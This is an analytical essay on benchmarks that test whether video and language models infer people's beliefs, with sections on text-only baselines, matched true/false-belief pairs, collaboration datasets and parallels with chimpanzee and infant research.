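GPT-4o scored 100% on GridToM's false-belief scenes, slightly better than people, but the true-belief scenes showed that it answered "mistaken" nearly every time. In the apple example, a program that does this would say the woman expects the apple in the bag whether she was out of the room or stood next to her partner and watched him move it. Llama 3.3 70B answered "mistaken" for every written story.

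Averaging the two scores doesn't solve the problem. Let $T$ and $F$ be the accuracy on true-belief and false-belief scenes, $B$ the share of pairs with both answers right, and $N$ the share with neither right. Then

$$\frac{T+F}{2}=\frac{1+B-N}{2}$$

The question has two options, and the correct one differs between the two scenes, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. Averaging the two scores gives it half a point for the pair, even though its answer didn't depend on the door. It gets no points if the pair is scored as a unit, because both answers must be right.

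Flipping a coin for every answer would get 25% of pairs right, and every model that received text and video did worse because it gave the same answer twice. From video alone, GPT-4o got both scenes right in 5.6% of pairs, both wrong in another 5.6%, and only one right in the remaining 88.8%, where it apparently named the same room both times. When it changed its answer, it was wrong both times as often as it was right both times, so there is no sign that the door helped it answer correctly.

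Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the models rely too heavily on patterns from false-belief tasks. This is plausible, since the Sally-Anne test is famous and most written versions of it end with a character holding a false belief. But the same model can also make the opposite error. In Liao and colleagues' written stories, a system built on GPT-4o tended to give an object's real location even when the character had missed the move. A benchmark with only false-belief scenes or only true-belief scenes would reward one of these habits.

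The models' errors are slightly excusable because the written account describes the yellow triangle as able to see everything outside its room, but never as actually seeing the white one leave. A very literal reader might therefore answer "red". But people had no trouble with this, and Doubao-1.5-pro got every pair right from the text.

The results from video alone are harder to interpret, because a model may lose track of the triangles. Li, Liu and colleagues checked this with simple questions, such as which colours the triangles are and which room one of them entered. GPT-4o answered 75.9% correctly, even when given both text and video, while people answered 99.9% correctly. People also did worse on true beliefs with only the video, apparently because some doubted that a triangle could see everything through an open doorway.

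GridToM also has second-order questions, which ask what room the white triangle believes the yellow triangle thinks the white one is in. GPT-4o got both versions right in 5.3% of cases. But the answers in the published examples of second-order true beliefs look swapped. In one, the white triangle sees that the yellow triangle's door is open as the white one leaves the red room, so it should expect the yellow one to know that it has left, but the listed answer is "red". People scored 99.9% on these items, so the mistake is probably only in the published examples, but the second-order labels should be checked before anyone relies on them.

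### Removing the video

A text-only control gives the model the question and the options but no video. Any score above chance must then come from the wording and from general knowledge about people.

The table compares this with the same models' scores when they get more input. The MoMentS scores are for short clips of the relevant scene. "Speech" means a transcript of what people say.

| Benchmark | Model | Question only | Speech added | Speech and video added |
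|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsycheMME | Qwen3.5 9B | 64.0% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
| PsycheMME | MiniCPM-V4.5 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 69.7% |
| MoMentS | LLaVA-Video 7B | 40.1% | 45.6% | 52.0% |
| MoMentS | InternVL2.5 8B | 36.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| MoMentS | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |

On PsycheMME, Qwen3.5 9B scored 64.0% without any video or audio, which was higher than four of the 17 models that received the full input. Adding the video and audio raised its score by only 12.5 points.

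The way Hu and colleagues made the questions helps explain this. One AI agent proposed a question and an answer, a second answered it from the video without knowing the proposed answer, and a third compared the two. Five researchers with a psychology background then all had to approve the question. This process carefully checks that the video supports the answer, but it doesn't remove questions that a sensible person could answer without the video.

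Some of these questions ask what one should say to somebody, or whether an offer of help would respect the person's wishes. Knowing good manners helps a lot with such questions, and a robot would need that knowledge too. PsycheMME can therefore still be a useful test of social judgement when a model scores highly from the text alone, but its total score is a poor measure of how much a model infers from watching people. Hu and colleagues ran this text-only control on only two models, and neither was Gemini 3.6 Flash, so their results don't show how much of that model's 85.7% depends on the video.

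The video matters much more for some questions than for others. Qwen scored 30.7 points lower on questions about who is doing what to whom when it had only the speech than when it had both speech and pictures. It also needed the right record of earlier interactions to do well on memory questions. On 40 of these, it scored 42.5% with no record, 45.0% with somebody else's record, and 82.5% with the right one.

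Hu and colleagues also use a second score, which credits a correct answer only if an AI judge finds that the explanation is logical and fits the cues in the video. Qwen kept 89% of its points under this score without the video and 87% with it, and MiniCPM-V4.5 showed the same pattern. Models can evidently make up a plausible explanation from the question, so the check doesn't show that a model used the video, though it may catch bad reasoning.

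Villa-Cueva and colleagues worked to make the answers harder to guess while writing MoMentS. In their first pilot, models scored between 55% and 61% without any context. For the final version, 16 annotators alternated weekly between writing questions and writing wrong answers to each other's questions. Their software gave each new question to GPT-4o or its smaller version six times, with the options in a different order each time. It flagged the wrong answers as too weak if the model picked the correct answer at least five times.

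This lowered the scores without context to between 35% and 40%, a large improvement but still well above the chance score of 25%. The threshold for flagging a question is lenient. If a model has a two-thirds chance of guessing the right answer each time, the question has about a 65% chance of not being flagged.

Even the best model on MoMentS, LLaVA-Video 72B, got most of its score from text. It scored 62.1% with the transcript alone and 67.7% with the video added. The smaller models did worst on belief and on "percepts", the ability closest to visual access, which covers what a character can see or hear. Some models did worse with longer videos. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 38.1% when given the transcript and video of the whole film up to the scene, only two points more than it scored from the question alone.

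On SIV-Bench, by contrast, text-only scores stayed near the chance level of 20%, which is good evidence that a model can't answer the benchmark's questions just by picking the most natural-sounding option. SIV-Bench covers social interaction and has 5,455 questions on 2,792 clips, according to Hu and colleagues.

### When the text-only score is below chance

EgoToM filtered its questions more strictly than MoMentS. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues gave every question to GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B without context, and threw out those that either model kept getting right. As a result, GPT-4-Turbo without context scores about 18% on the remaining belief questions and 6% on the questions about next actions.

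These scores are too low to come from guessing. The researchers removed the questions on which GPT-4-Turbo's top answer was right, so its top answer is usually wrong on those that remain. A program could exploit this by excluding that answer and picking at random from the other three. It would score $(1-0.06)/3$, or 31%, on next actions, but only 27% on belief, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among all four.

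Selecting questions this way also makes the video look more useful to GPT-4-Turbo than it is. Its belief score rises from 18% without context to 45% with video, but a fairer starting point would be the 25% expected from guessing. Models that the researchers didn't use for the selection can still guess some of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 36% on belief from the question alone and 40% with a written description of everything the wearer had done.

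Even with the video, GPT-4o scored 20.4% on the belief questions, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps it made little use of the video and has the same bias toward certain answers as GPT-4-Turbo.

### Training on the questions alone

A model that hasn't been trained on a benchmark can use only those shortcuts that match what it has already learned elsewhere. On MMToM-QA's belief questions, for example, GPT-4o scored lower than a program that always gives the same answer. Any program given a few dozen questions with their answers would detect how common that answer is, but the wording of the questions doesn't suggest it.

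To find such patterns, researchers can train a model on the test questions without the videos. They divide the questions into, say, five parts. The model trains on four parts, with the right answers marked, and then answers the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested the model on each part. The model never trains on a question it is tested on, so if it beats chance, it must have learned a pattern that the questions share. All the questions about one video should stay in the same part, so that the model can't use facts from one question to answer another about the same video.

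A trained model might pick out right answers by simple cues. For example, they may be longer or mention fewer objects. In EgoToM, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the right answers after reading what happened next and the wrong ones without reading it, which could easily make their styles differ. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues noticed that the wrong answers about actions contained more adverbs than the human narration and had GPT-4-Turbo simplify them. A trained model might detect differences that a human reader would miss.

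Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on 3,657 video questions, none of them from PsycheMME, and its score on PsycheMME rose from 47.7% to 72.6%. They left the part of the model that processes images unchanged. The model may have learned to use the visual information better, or it may have learned what right answers tend to look like and how to present them. Training a second copy on the same questions without the videos would separate these explanations. The second copy's score would also be a better baseline than chance for any model that has trained on similar questions.

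This method can miss subtle patterns too, because EgoToM has only 334 belief questions and each round would have about 267 to train on. Deleting every question that the trained model gets right would repeat EgoToM's problem, because the remaining questions would be those on which the pattern points to the wrong answer. It is safer to rewrite the options, or to report how well other models do on the questions that the trained model got wrong.

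Matched pairs avoid most of this trouble. In GridToM's first-order questions, both scenes of a pair have the same question and options but different right answers. A program that receives only the question can't tell the scenes apart. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it will get exactly half of the scenes right but never both scenes of a pair, however long it trains.

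## Do collaboration datasets test belief, or attention and the next action?

GridToM can have matched pairs because its triangles follow a script. People working together usually don't follow one, so researchers have to ask them what they believe or guess. *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) had pairs of people play a game and paused it every 75 seconds to ask what they believed.

### MindCraft: pausing the game to ask

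The pairs played 100 games in Minecraft and could talk only by text chat. In each game, they had to make a particular material, such as an emerald block, by hitting some blocks and stacking others. Each player typically had only part of the recipe and some of the tools. For example, one player might know how to make yellow wool but not what it was for, while the other knew that it was used to make the emerald block but not how to make the wool.

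At each pause, both players answered three questions: whether one of them had made a certain material, whether one of them knew how to make a certain material, and what one of them was making at that moment. The questions came in pairs, so while one player said whether she had made blue wool, her partner said whether he thought she had.

MindCraft stops the game to ask players what they think their partner believes, and the partner's own answer shows whether they are right. This is a very good way to label beliefs about another person. In TBD, volunteers had to judge from video what one person thought another believed. Stopping the game also means that players don't have to talk and act at once, as people do in BOSS. The main drawback is that a question about blue wool may make a player think about blue wool for the first time.

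Bara and colleagues count two matching answers as common ground, which is looser than the usual meaning because two players can agree without knowing it. Players agreed about 80% of the time throughout the game on whether someone had made a material. Agreement on what a player was currently making rose from about 12% at the start to over 60% at the end.

Bara and colleagues take the rise as a sign that partners come to understand each other, but it may also reflect the game, since fewer things are left to make near the end. A game has between 5 and 10 objects, so two players naming objects at random would agree 10% to 20% of the time. Players therefore had practically no idea what their partner was doing at the start. The steady 80% also needs a baseline, because if most of the materials in the questions did not exist yet, two players who always answered "no" would agree most of the time.

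In a pilot of 32 games, players with different recipes and tools agreed about each other's knowledge 38.5% of the time, compared with 52.9% for players with the same recipes and tools. These percentages are consistent with agreement in 10 of 26 cases and 9 of 17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Bara and colleagues also trained models to predict a partner's mental state from one player's point of view. They conclude that language matters for this, but less than the shared surroundings and the actions the players see each other take.

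### Does it help to predict what a partner knows?

*Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) builds on MindCraft and adds a practical goal. A player with half the recipe has to infer the missing half from the dialogue to complete the plan. A model would presumably do this better if it first predicted what the partner knows.

There are two reasons to expect less. The model would calculate its predictions about the partner from the same chat and video that the part completing the plan can use. If the partner types that she can make yellow wool, that part already has the message. The predictions therefore add no information about the game, and can help only if training on the players' answers teaches the model to detect something it would otherwise miss.

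A player can also infer a lot from the recipe. If he can make yellow wool but none of his own steps uses it, one of his partner's steps probably does. A program could make the same inference from the recipe's structure without considering what anybody knows.

To test fairly whether predicting mental states helps a model plan, researchers could replace those predictions with equally detailed ones about something else, such as which blocks are in view. If the plans improved just as much, the benefit would come from the extra training and not from theory of mind.

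### CoMind: two people in a kitchen

*CoMind* (Gavryushin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies collaboration in real kitchens rather than in a game. The dataset contains 80 unscripted cooking sessions, about 41 hours in all, with 125 participants in 55 kitchens. In each session, a leader knows the recipe and a helper doesn't.

The recordings avoid several problems with the older datasets. Both participants wear glasses that track their gaze, whereas only one in each TBD pair did. Their faces are visible, unlike those in BOSS. The 25 test sessions have different participants from the training sessions, so a model can't score well by memorizing particular people's habits.

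The benchmark has three tasks, and in each the model can use the previous ten seconds of speech.

- **Joint attention.** The model receives one frame from each person's glasses, taken when both are attending to the same thing. It must name the object, draw a box around it in both views, and say what drew their attention to it (action, gaze, speech or gesture).
- **The helper's next action.** The leader has just done or said something that will make the helper act. The model must predict the action as a verb and an object, such as "grab salt", draw a box around the object, and identify the kind of cue.
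- **The coming handover.** Before anyone reaches for the object, the model must predict what one person will hand to the other, who will give it, who will prompt the handover and how, and when it will happen.

None of these tasks includes a question about anyone's beliefs. The first comes closest to testing for a mental state, but its labels don't require either person to be aware of the other's attention, because the criterion in the annotation guide is "behavioral coordination or awareness". The annotators found 8,513 moments of joint attention, or one every 17 seconds. The model also doesn't have to detect joint attention, because its presence is given in the prompt.

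### The case for predicting actions

Gavryushin and colleagues chose these tasks deliberately. They criticise benchmarks such as EgoToM, MuMA-ToM and MoMentS for testing theory of mind through questions about a video, often with multiple-choice answers, which they call unrealistic. A helper in a real kitchen has to work out what the leader wants and do it in time, without a list of possible beliefs to choose from.

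This is a strong argument, and predicting actions has another advantage. The recording shows whether the helper took the salt, so the label for his action doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion of his beliefs. The label for the second task still depends partly on opinion, because annotators had to decide whether the helper would have acted the same way without the leader.

CoMind's annotations don't connect an action to the belief behind it. Suppose the leader asks for the salt, and the helper can't see it. Under the annotation guide, the right answer may be "open cupboard". If the leader had moved the salt to a drawer while the helper was at the sink, opening the cupboard would show that the helper falsely believed the salt was still there. But a model could predict that action just by learning that people keep salt in cupboards. CoMind has no label for where the helper thinks the salt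 is, and no matched recording in which he sees it move.

The tasks are also less open-ended than the argument suggests. In handover prediction, the model is told that a handover is coming and picks the direction, initiator and type of cue from short lists. A real helper would first have to work out whether the leader wanted anything.

### Constant answers in CoMind

Gavryushin and colleagues report the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer. The table compares this baseline with the accuracy of the best model not trained on CoMind and the better of two Qwen3-VL models that they fine-tuned on it.

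| Task | What the model predicts | Most frequent answer | Best without fine-tuning | Best with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attention | Kind of cue | 0.465 | 0.463 | 0.478 |
| Joint attention | Object | 0.207 | 0.429 | 0.332 |
| Next action | Kind of cue | 0.404 | 0.535 | 0.550 |
| Next action | Verb | 0.343 | 0.138 | 0.651 |
| Next action | Object | 0.066 | 0.437 | 0.431 |
| Handover | Who gives to whom | 0.486 | 0.652 | 0.614 |
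| Handover | Who prompts it | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.729 |
| Handover | Kind of cue | 0.467 | 0.348 | 0.371 |
| Handover | Object | 0.105 | 0.400 | 0.362 |

Models clearly do better at naming objects than a program that ignores the video and always gives the most frequent answer. Every model does worse than that program at identifying who prompts a handover, where the most frequent answer is presumably the leader, who knows what the recipe needs next. Gavryushin and colleagues write that training on CoMind is critical for teaching models the "who" and "how" of collaboration, but the program would beat their fine-tuned models on both.

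The scores are consistent with a test set of 210 handovers. At that size, on the question of who started the handover, the best model gets only 12 fewer answers right than always giving the same answer would. That gap is too small to show that the model is bad at this, but there is no sign that it is good at it. On the question of what kind of cue led to joint attention, the best model beats the constant answer by about one percentage point.

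The results for the joint-attention boxes are similar. Gavryushin and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning raised the larger Qwen model's score from almost zero to 0.156 in the left-hand view, but a baseline that draws a box of average size at the average position scored 0.177. People tend to turn towards what they are working on, so the object is often in about the same part of the picture.

### What the gain on verbs means

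Fine-tuning had its largest effect on verbs. The larger Qwen model's verb score rose from 0.138 to 0.651, nearly twice the constant score of 0.343. The test participants were not in the training data, so the model must have learned something that carries over to new pairs of cooks.

That may partly reflect the annotators' conventions. They labelled only the first step towards what the leader wanted. If the leader says "Cut the chicken" and the chicken is in the fridge, the correct answer is "open fridge". A model that answers "cut chicken" is marked wrong on both the verb and the object, even though its answer matches the request. Gavryushin and colleagues also merged the verbs into 21 standard ones, so "take", "pick" and "hold" all became "grab".

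On verbs, every model without fine-tuning scored below a baseline that always gives the most frequent verb, which suggests that the models were missing the convention as well as the cook's intention. Of the larger model's 51-point gain from fine-tuning, the first 20 points would only bring it level with that baseline, and the other 31 require using the input. On objects, the same model rose only from 0.351 to 0.431, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.437 without any training on CoMind.

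Speech is the most helpful input. Given only the final frame, Gemini 3 Flash named the right object 23.8% of the time. Adding five earlier frames raised this to 28.7%, adding a transcript of the last ten seconds instead raised it to 37.5%, and adding both raised it to 37.8%. The transcript contains the object's label in only about 14% of cases, so the model isn't just copying a word, although this count misses synonyms.

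Given these results, the next-action task mainly tests following requests in context. This often involves inferring what somebody wants, but it rarely requires keeping track of what they have failed to see. Gavryushin and colleagues could test this tracking by occasionally pausing to ask the helper where he thinks things are, as Bara and colleagues did with their players.

### MOSAIC: saying one thing and walking another way

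Predicting a person's action is one way to connect belief with behaviour. Another is to give a model a body and test whether it acts on the beliefs it states, as *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) does with the MOSAIC benchmark.

Two characters stand in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One character, Marie, knows which box it is, and the other has to find out from her movements, gaze, facial expression and speech. They take turns for ten rounds and exchange words in rounds 3, 6 and 9. At the end, the box nearer to the second character opens.

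Marie either helps or competes with him, and is told either to act on her own preferences or to consider what he will infer. Each model gets 50 trials in each of the four resulting conditions. He should find the reward in three of them. Even a competing Marie should reveal where it is if she walks to the box she likes without thinking about him. He should end up at the wrong box only when she competes and considers his beliefs.

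Yan and colleagues tested 13 models: 11 vision-language models (which take still images and text), a text-only model, and PCM-LLM, a system with a separate theory-of-mind module. PCM-LLM produced the expected result in 70% to 92% of trials, depending on the condition. No other model did significantly better than 50% in any condition. Several did much worse, mostly because the second character never got nearer to either box.

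For nearly all the models, the box he chose had no detectable connection to where the reward was. Excluding PCM-LLM's results, two out of about 40 were statistically significant, the number expected by chance.

In some trials the characters said the right thing and then did something else. In one, Marie was competing but told the truth about the reward in all three conversations. Her partner agreed, then walked to the other box. In another, Marie wrote that she would move towards the light box as a hint, but she chose "right forward" when the box was on her left.

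Yan and colleagues see a gap between inferring beliefs and acting on them. The second example suggests that the model may instead be unable to tell left from right. A character can turn towards a box by naming it, but to move, it has to give a direction relative to its own body. Two controls would separate the explanations. In one, characters could walk to a named box. In the other, a lone character would be told where the reward is, to test whether it can get there. A model that fails the second control has a problem with steering, whether or not it can infer its partner's beliefs.

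Some models also misinterpreted the instructions. Marie's attitude to her partner is given as a percentage, and one model treated 50% as neutral when it was meant as moderately positive, so it found no strong reason to help.

PCM-LLM's success shows that the task is possible. It is weaker evidence that the theory-of-mind module caused this success, because PCM-LLM also has its own planner for choosing movements. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two of the vision-language models on PCM-LLM's actions. The smaller one improved from about 0.4 to 0.7 when Marie was supposed to deceive her partner, but both got worse when she was supposed to help him. A character who tends to go to the wrong box for any reason would produce the same pattern.

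The pictures contributed little. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with blank images, one model's Marie moved and looked towards the reward more consistently in the basic helping condition. The models receive the positions of the boxes and characters as text, so they don't need the pictures. All the vision-language models in MOSAIC are open models with at most 15 billion weights, so we can infer very little from the results about the best current models. Nobody has tested people on the task either.

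### MindPower: bringing Alice the apple

In the apple scene, a helper robot should notice that the woman is looking in the wrong place, then tell her about the drawer or bring her the apple. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces 590 simulated household scenes to test this kind of help. Somebody has a false belief in 390 of them, and in the other 200 the robot has to infer an unstated goal, such as finding a knife after putting a carrot on a cutting board.

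In one false-belief scene, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves. David puts it in the fridge. Alice comes back and walks around. After watching the whole video, the model must describe what happened, state its beliefs (including what it thinks Alice believes), and give its desire, intention, decision and actions. A good answer ends with walking to the fridge, opening it, taking the apple and walking to Alice.

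The table gives some of the results. "Belief" measures how similar the model's text is to the reference text, on a scale up to 100. "Actions" is the percentage of the reference actions that the answer contains.

| Who answered | Belief | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained on MindPower | 46.5 | 15.4 |

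The belief and action columns measure different things, so the drop from 39.5 to 2.9 isn't necessarily a gap between knowing and doing. A belief stated in different words still gets some credit, while an action has to match both the verb and the object. People scored only 26.3 on actions, though they presumably know how to fetch an apple from a fridge. Three models scored zero because they mostly gave commands such as "scan" and "identify", which the robot can't carry out. Part of the gain from training probably comes from learning which words to use, as with the verbs in CoMind.

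Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for its decision and actions without the earlier steps, and its action score fell from 2.9 to 0.8. This is some evidence that stating beliefs helps a model act. But the test set has about 118 scenes, and if each needs about five actions, the difference is only about a dozen correct actions.

A bigger problem is that a robot could give the right help without inferring what Alice believes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misinterpret the beginning of a scene and still act correctly if it correctly identifies where the object ended up. Alice is already wandering about when she comes back, so she obviously wants something. A robot that always fetched whatever someone had moved would do well in most of these scenes.

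It would fail in a true-belief control, where Alice watches David put the apple in the fridge, then comes back to look for her keys. MindPower has no such matched scenes. In some of its scenes, the object ends up out of the camera's view, and the right response is to tell the person that it has moved. Those scenes are better tests of correcting a belief, because the robot has nothing to fetch.

### MindHelper: knowing when to help

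Watching the whole video first also makes the task easier, since a real robot has to decide when to act. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a live version of MindPower in which the robot watches a scene unfold and can act or stay silent at each step. The robot is meant to step in only when a person's false belief or unstated goal gets in the way of what she is doing. If Alice is wrong about the apple but is busy reading, the robot should leave her alone.

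| Model | Stepped in when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Average of the two | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 55.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 53.2% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 67.8% | 14.4% |
| Always silent | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |

OneThinker, a model built for reasoning about video, never acted in any scene, so it gets the same scores as a program that always stays silent. Most of the other models score close to that, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Their description of the silence score doesn't quite fit the results. They define it as a share of whole scenes, but another model scored 99.96%, which would require at least 2,500 scenes. If they counted individual moments instead, a nearly perfect score is easy to get, because a robot has nothing to do most of the time.

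MindClaw, the researchers' own system, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is, much like a last-seen table. A separate component decides when to update the table, reason about it or act. Removing the table cut the share of completed tasks from 14.4% to zero.

That is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a record of beliefs can guide action, but the ablation doesn't prove it because it removes more than beliefs. MindClaw's table also stores the objects' real locations, which the robot needs to fetch them, and the rest of the system uses the table to decide when to act. Deleting only the people's beliefs and keeping the real locations would show how much those beliefs contribute.

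## Could a system pass these tests without representing beliefs?

MindClaw's table is meant to record where each person thinks each object is. If the location column were instead labelled "where each person last saw it", the woman's entry in the apple scene would still be "bag". A program that uses the rule that people search where they last saw an object predicts her walk to the bag just as well as one that attributes a belief to her. Psychologists and philosophers have debated for decades what distinguishes using such a rule from attributing beliefs, mostly in chimpanzees and infants.

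### The behaviour-reading objection

According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, it was already clear in 1997 that apes could predict what others would do from behavioural cues, but it was unclear whether they did so by understanding mental states. Some of the best-known evidence comes from competition over food. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes work by Hare and colleagues in which a low-ranking chimpanzee watches someone hide food. The chimpanzee is more likely to go for the food if a dominant rival did not see where it was hidden.

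Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees form concepts about regularities in behaviour. They argue that we explain nothing more by supposing that chimpanzees also think of those regularities in terms of mental states. The low-ranking animal may have learned that rivals go for food if they were facing it when it disappeared. To work out that the rival saw the food, it would first have to notice where the rival was and which way the rival was facing, and those facts alone predict the rival's behaviour. Penn and Povinelli applied the same argument to a wider range of animal experiments in 2007.

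It is hard to design a test that only a system that represents beliefs could pass. The test has to indicate whether a person saw an event, and a system can use a rule based on that cue. One such rule is "people search where they last saw the object". True-belief controls don't rule it out, because it also gives the right answer when a woman watches an apple being moved to a drawer and so last saw it there. Unlike the constant answers that score well on TBD, this rule uses the video, and it would get every first-order pair in GridToM right.

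A system can pick the right room in GridToM by assuming that anyone who missed the white triangle's move is wrong about where it is. The test offers only two rooms as answers, the one the white triangle is in and the one it left, so the system needs no record of what the yellow triangle saw earlier. *Reading people or reading minds* lists a similar rule among several rival explanations of how infants pass false-belief tests, which is that they expect people who don't know where something is to get it wrong. Adding a third plausible room would expose the rule, because the rule wouldn't determine which of the two wrong rooms to pick.

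### Submentalizing and a simpler kind of belief tracking

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and doubts that some of these results involve reasoning about behaviour at all. She uses "submentalizing" for general processes, such as attention and memory, that produce the same responses as mindreading. In one experiment, adults count the dots they can see on the walls of a pictured room. They are slower if a cartoon figure in the room faces a different number of dots, which looks like automatic perspective-taking. Santiesteban, Heyes and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow in 2014 and found the same slowing. Since an arrow can't see, the figure may only have been directing people's attention to one side.

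Researchers can test this case by case. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes an experiment by Krupenye, Kano and colleagues in which great apes passed a false-belief test designed for infants, which measures where the viewer looks in anticipation. Heyes suggested that the movements on the screen might have drawn the apes' eyes to the right place. Krupenye and colleagues then replaced the people with moving shapes, and the apes no longer looked ahead to the right place. Video benchmarks could use the same control. If a model gives the same answer when a moving box replaces the person in a video, it is probably not inferring what the person believes.

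In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed a compromise in which people have two systems. One reasons about beliefs flexibly, but slowly and with effort. The other is fast and tracks something simpler, which they call registration. Roughly, a person registers an object at the place where she last encountered it, which is almost exactly what a last-seen table records.

Registration relates a person, an object and a place, so it leaves out how the person thinks of the object. Suppose the woman sees her partner put a gift-wrapped box in the drawer and doesn't know that her apple is inside. She has registered the box in the drawer, but she won't look there for the apple. Apperly and Butterfill predict that the fast system will fail in cases of mistaken identity like this one. A machine that only tracks encounters should fail in the same cases, so the prediction is useful for evaluating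 machines too.

In 2020, François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed two criteria for tests of theory of mind. Passing should require the subject to distinguish its own mental state from the other person's, and to represent a mental state rather than rely on a simpler process such as following attention. They concluded that many standard tests, including ones that ask people to name an emotion from a photograph, fail at least one criterion.

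For a video model, the equivalent of its own mental state is what it has worked out about the scene. GridToM's closed-door scenes meet the requirement to keep this separate from the agent's mental state, because the model receives the whole grid but must answer for a triangle that missed part of it. Most questions in EgoToM and Motion2Mind don't meet it, because nothing in them forces the person's view to differ from the model's. The other criterion is much harder to meet, and the last-seen rule is enough to make it doubtful that GridToM does.

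### One variable or many rules

Sceptics can always suggest another behavioural rule, but *Explaining without language* points out that an alternative explanation is not in itself evidence that chimpanzees don't read minds. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, defends the positive results on related grounds, arguing that good evidence comes from a test that would probably have gone the other way if the hypothesis were false. The mindreading experiments were designed to show whether the mindreading hypothesis was false, whereas a behavioural rule invented afterwards has only been fitted to the existing results.

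The psychologist Andrew Whiten offers a more constructive reply, which *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes as the nearest thing to a proposal both sides could accept. Suppose a system uses six kinds of evidence about what the woman knows, such as her facing the drawer, seeing it in a mirror or hearing it close, to predict five kinds of behaviour, such as where she will search, what she will say and whether she will be surprised. If the system has a separate rule for each pairing of evidence and behaviour, it needs $6\times5=30$ rules. If all the evidence feeds one variable that is used for every prediction, it needs $6+5=11$ links. Adding a seventh kind of evidence would take five more rules in the first system, but one more link in the second.

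So a single variable is the simpler explanation, and it can be tested. Researchers could train a model on a new cue, such as a text message telling the woman about the drawer, using only questions about where she will search. Without further training, the model should then also get her surprise right if it uses a single variable, but not if it uses separate rules.

Penn and Povinelli would answer that the variable in the middle could stand for something behavioural, such as "had a clear line to the object". On a functional view, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, this is partly a dispute about words. A state that tracks what someone has seen and guides many different predictions about her is a belief attribution, whatever one calls it. This view seems the most useful one for machines, because it replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system represents beliefs with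 the question of how wide a range of predictions its internal state can guide. A last-seen table can guide some of these predictions, but it would fail in cases such as those listed below.

| After she puts the apple in the bag on the table | Where she last saw it | Where she thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| She goes out and her partner moves it to the drawer | in the bag | in the bag |
| She goes out; he moves it and texts her | in the bag | in the drawer |
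| She goes out and comes back to find a fresh core on his plate | in the bag | eaten |
| She watches him put the closed bag in the cupboard | on the table | in the cupboard |

MuMA-ToM's characters tell each other where things are, as in the second row, but most false-belief scenes in the other benchmarks resemble the first row. The remaining rows also matter in practice. Cuzzolin argues that theory of mind improves prediction mainly in rare situations, where there is little past behaviour to go on. A rule learned from common scenes will do well on a benchmark made up of similar scenes.

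### Blindfolds that are secretly see-through

Povinelli and Vonk called for a different kind of experiment, in which the subject learns something about seeing from its own experience and must apply it to someone else. Atsushi Senju and colleagues ran one with 18-month-old infants in 2011. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and the others wore one that looked the same from outside but was see-through. Each infant then watched a puppet take away an object while an actor wore the same kind of blindfold the infant had worn.

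Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the place where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be, but those who had worn the see-through one did not. Both groups watched the same thing, so a rule about the actor's visible behaviour could not explain the difference. The infants had to draw on their own experience of wearing the blindfold.

Fumihiro Kano and colleagues adapted the design for great apes in 2019, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Apes expected a person behind it to act on a false belief only if they had found the barrier to be opaque up close. Ravens have passed a similar test with no onlooker in view. After they had learned to look through a peephole, ravens that heard another raven guarded their hidden food only if the peephole was open. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result.

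Even this design may not settle the matter. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the experiment Povinelli and Vonk proposed is open to their own criticism. An infant might learn "with this blindfold on, one can't follow things" and apply that to the actor, without thinking of anyone as seeing. Andrews prefers to test whether animals look for explanations when somebody behaves oddly. Senju's experiment also relies on anticipatory looking, and Kampis and colleagues reported in 2021 that two laboratories had failed to reproduce an earlier infant result based on that kind of measure.

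### A see-through screen for video models

A video model has no experience of wearing a blindfold, but researchers could give it first-person footage instead. They could build two screens, one red and one blue, that both look opaque from the room, though one is see-through from behind. A demonstration clip with no people in it would show the view from behind each screen. In the test clip, a woman would sit behind the red screen while her partner moved an apple from a bag to a drawer, and researchers would ask the model where she thinks the apple is.

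The test clip should be identical, frame for frame, whichever screen the demonstration showed to be see-through, so that only the demonstration determines the right answer. Researchers would also swap the colours so that a model couldn't learn that red means see-through. As with GridToM's pairs, a model would get credit only if it got both versions right. Researchers would also ask where the apple is now and whether the camera could see the table from behind the red screen. These two easy questions would show whether a failure had anything to do with belief.

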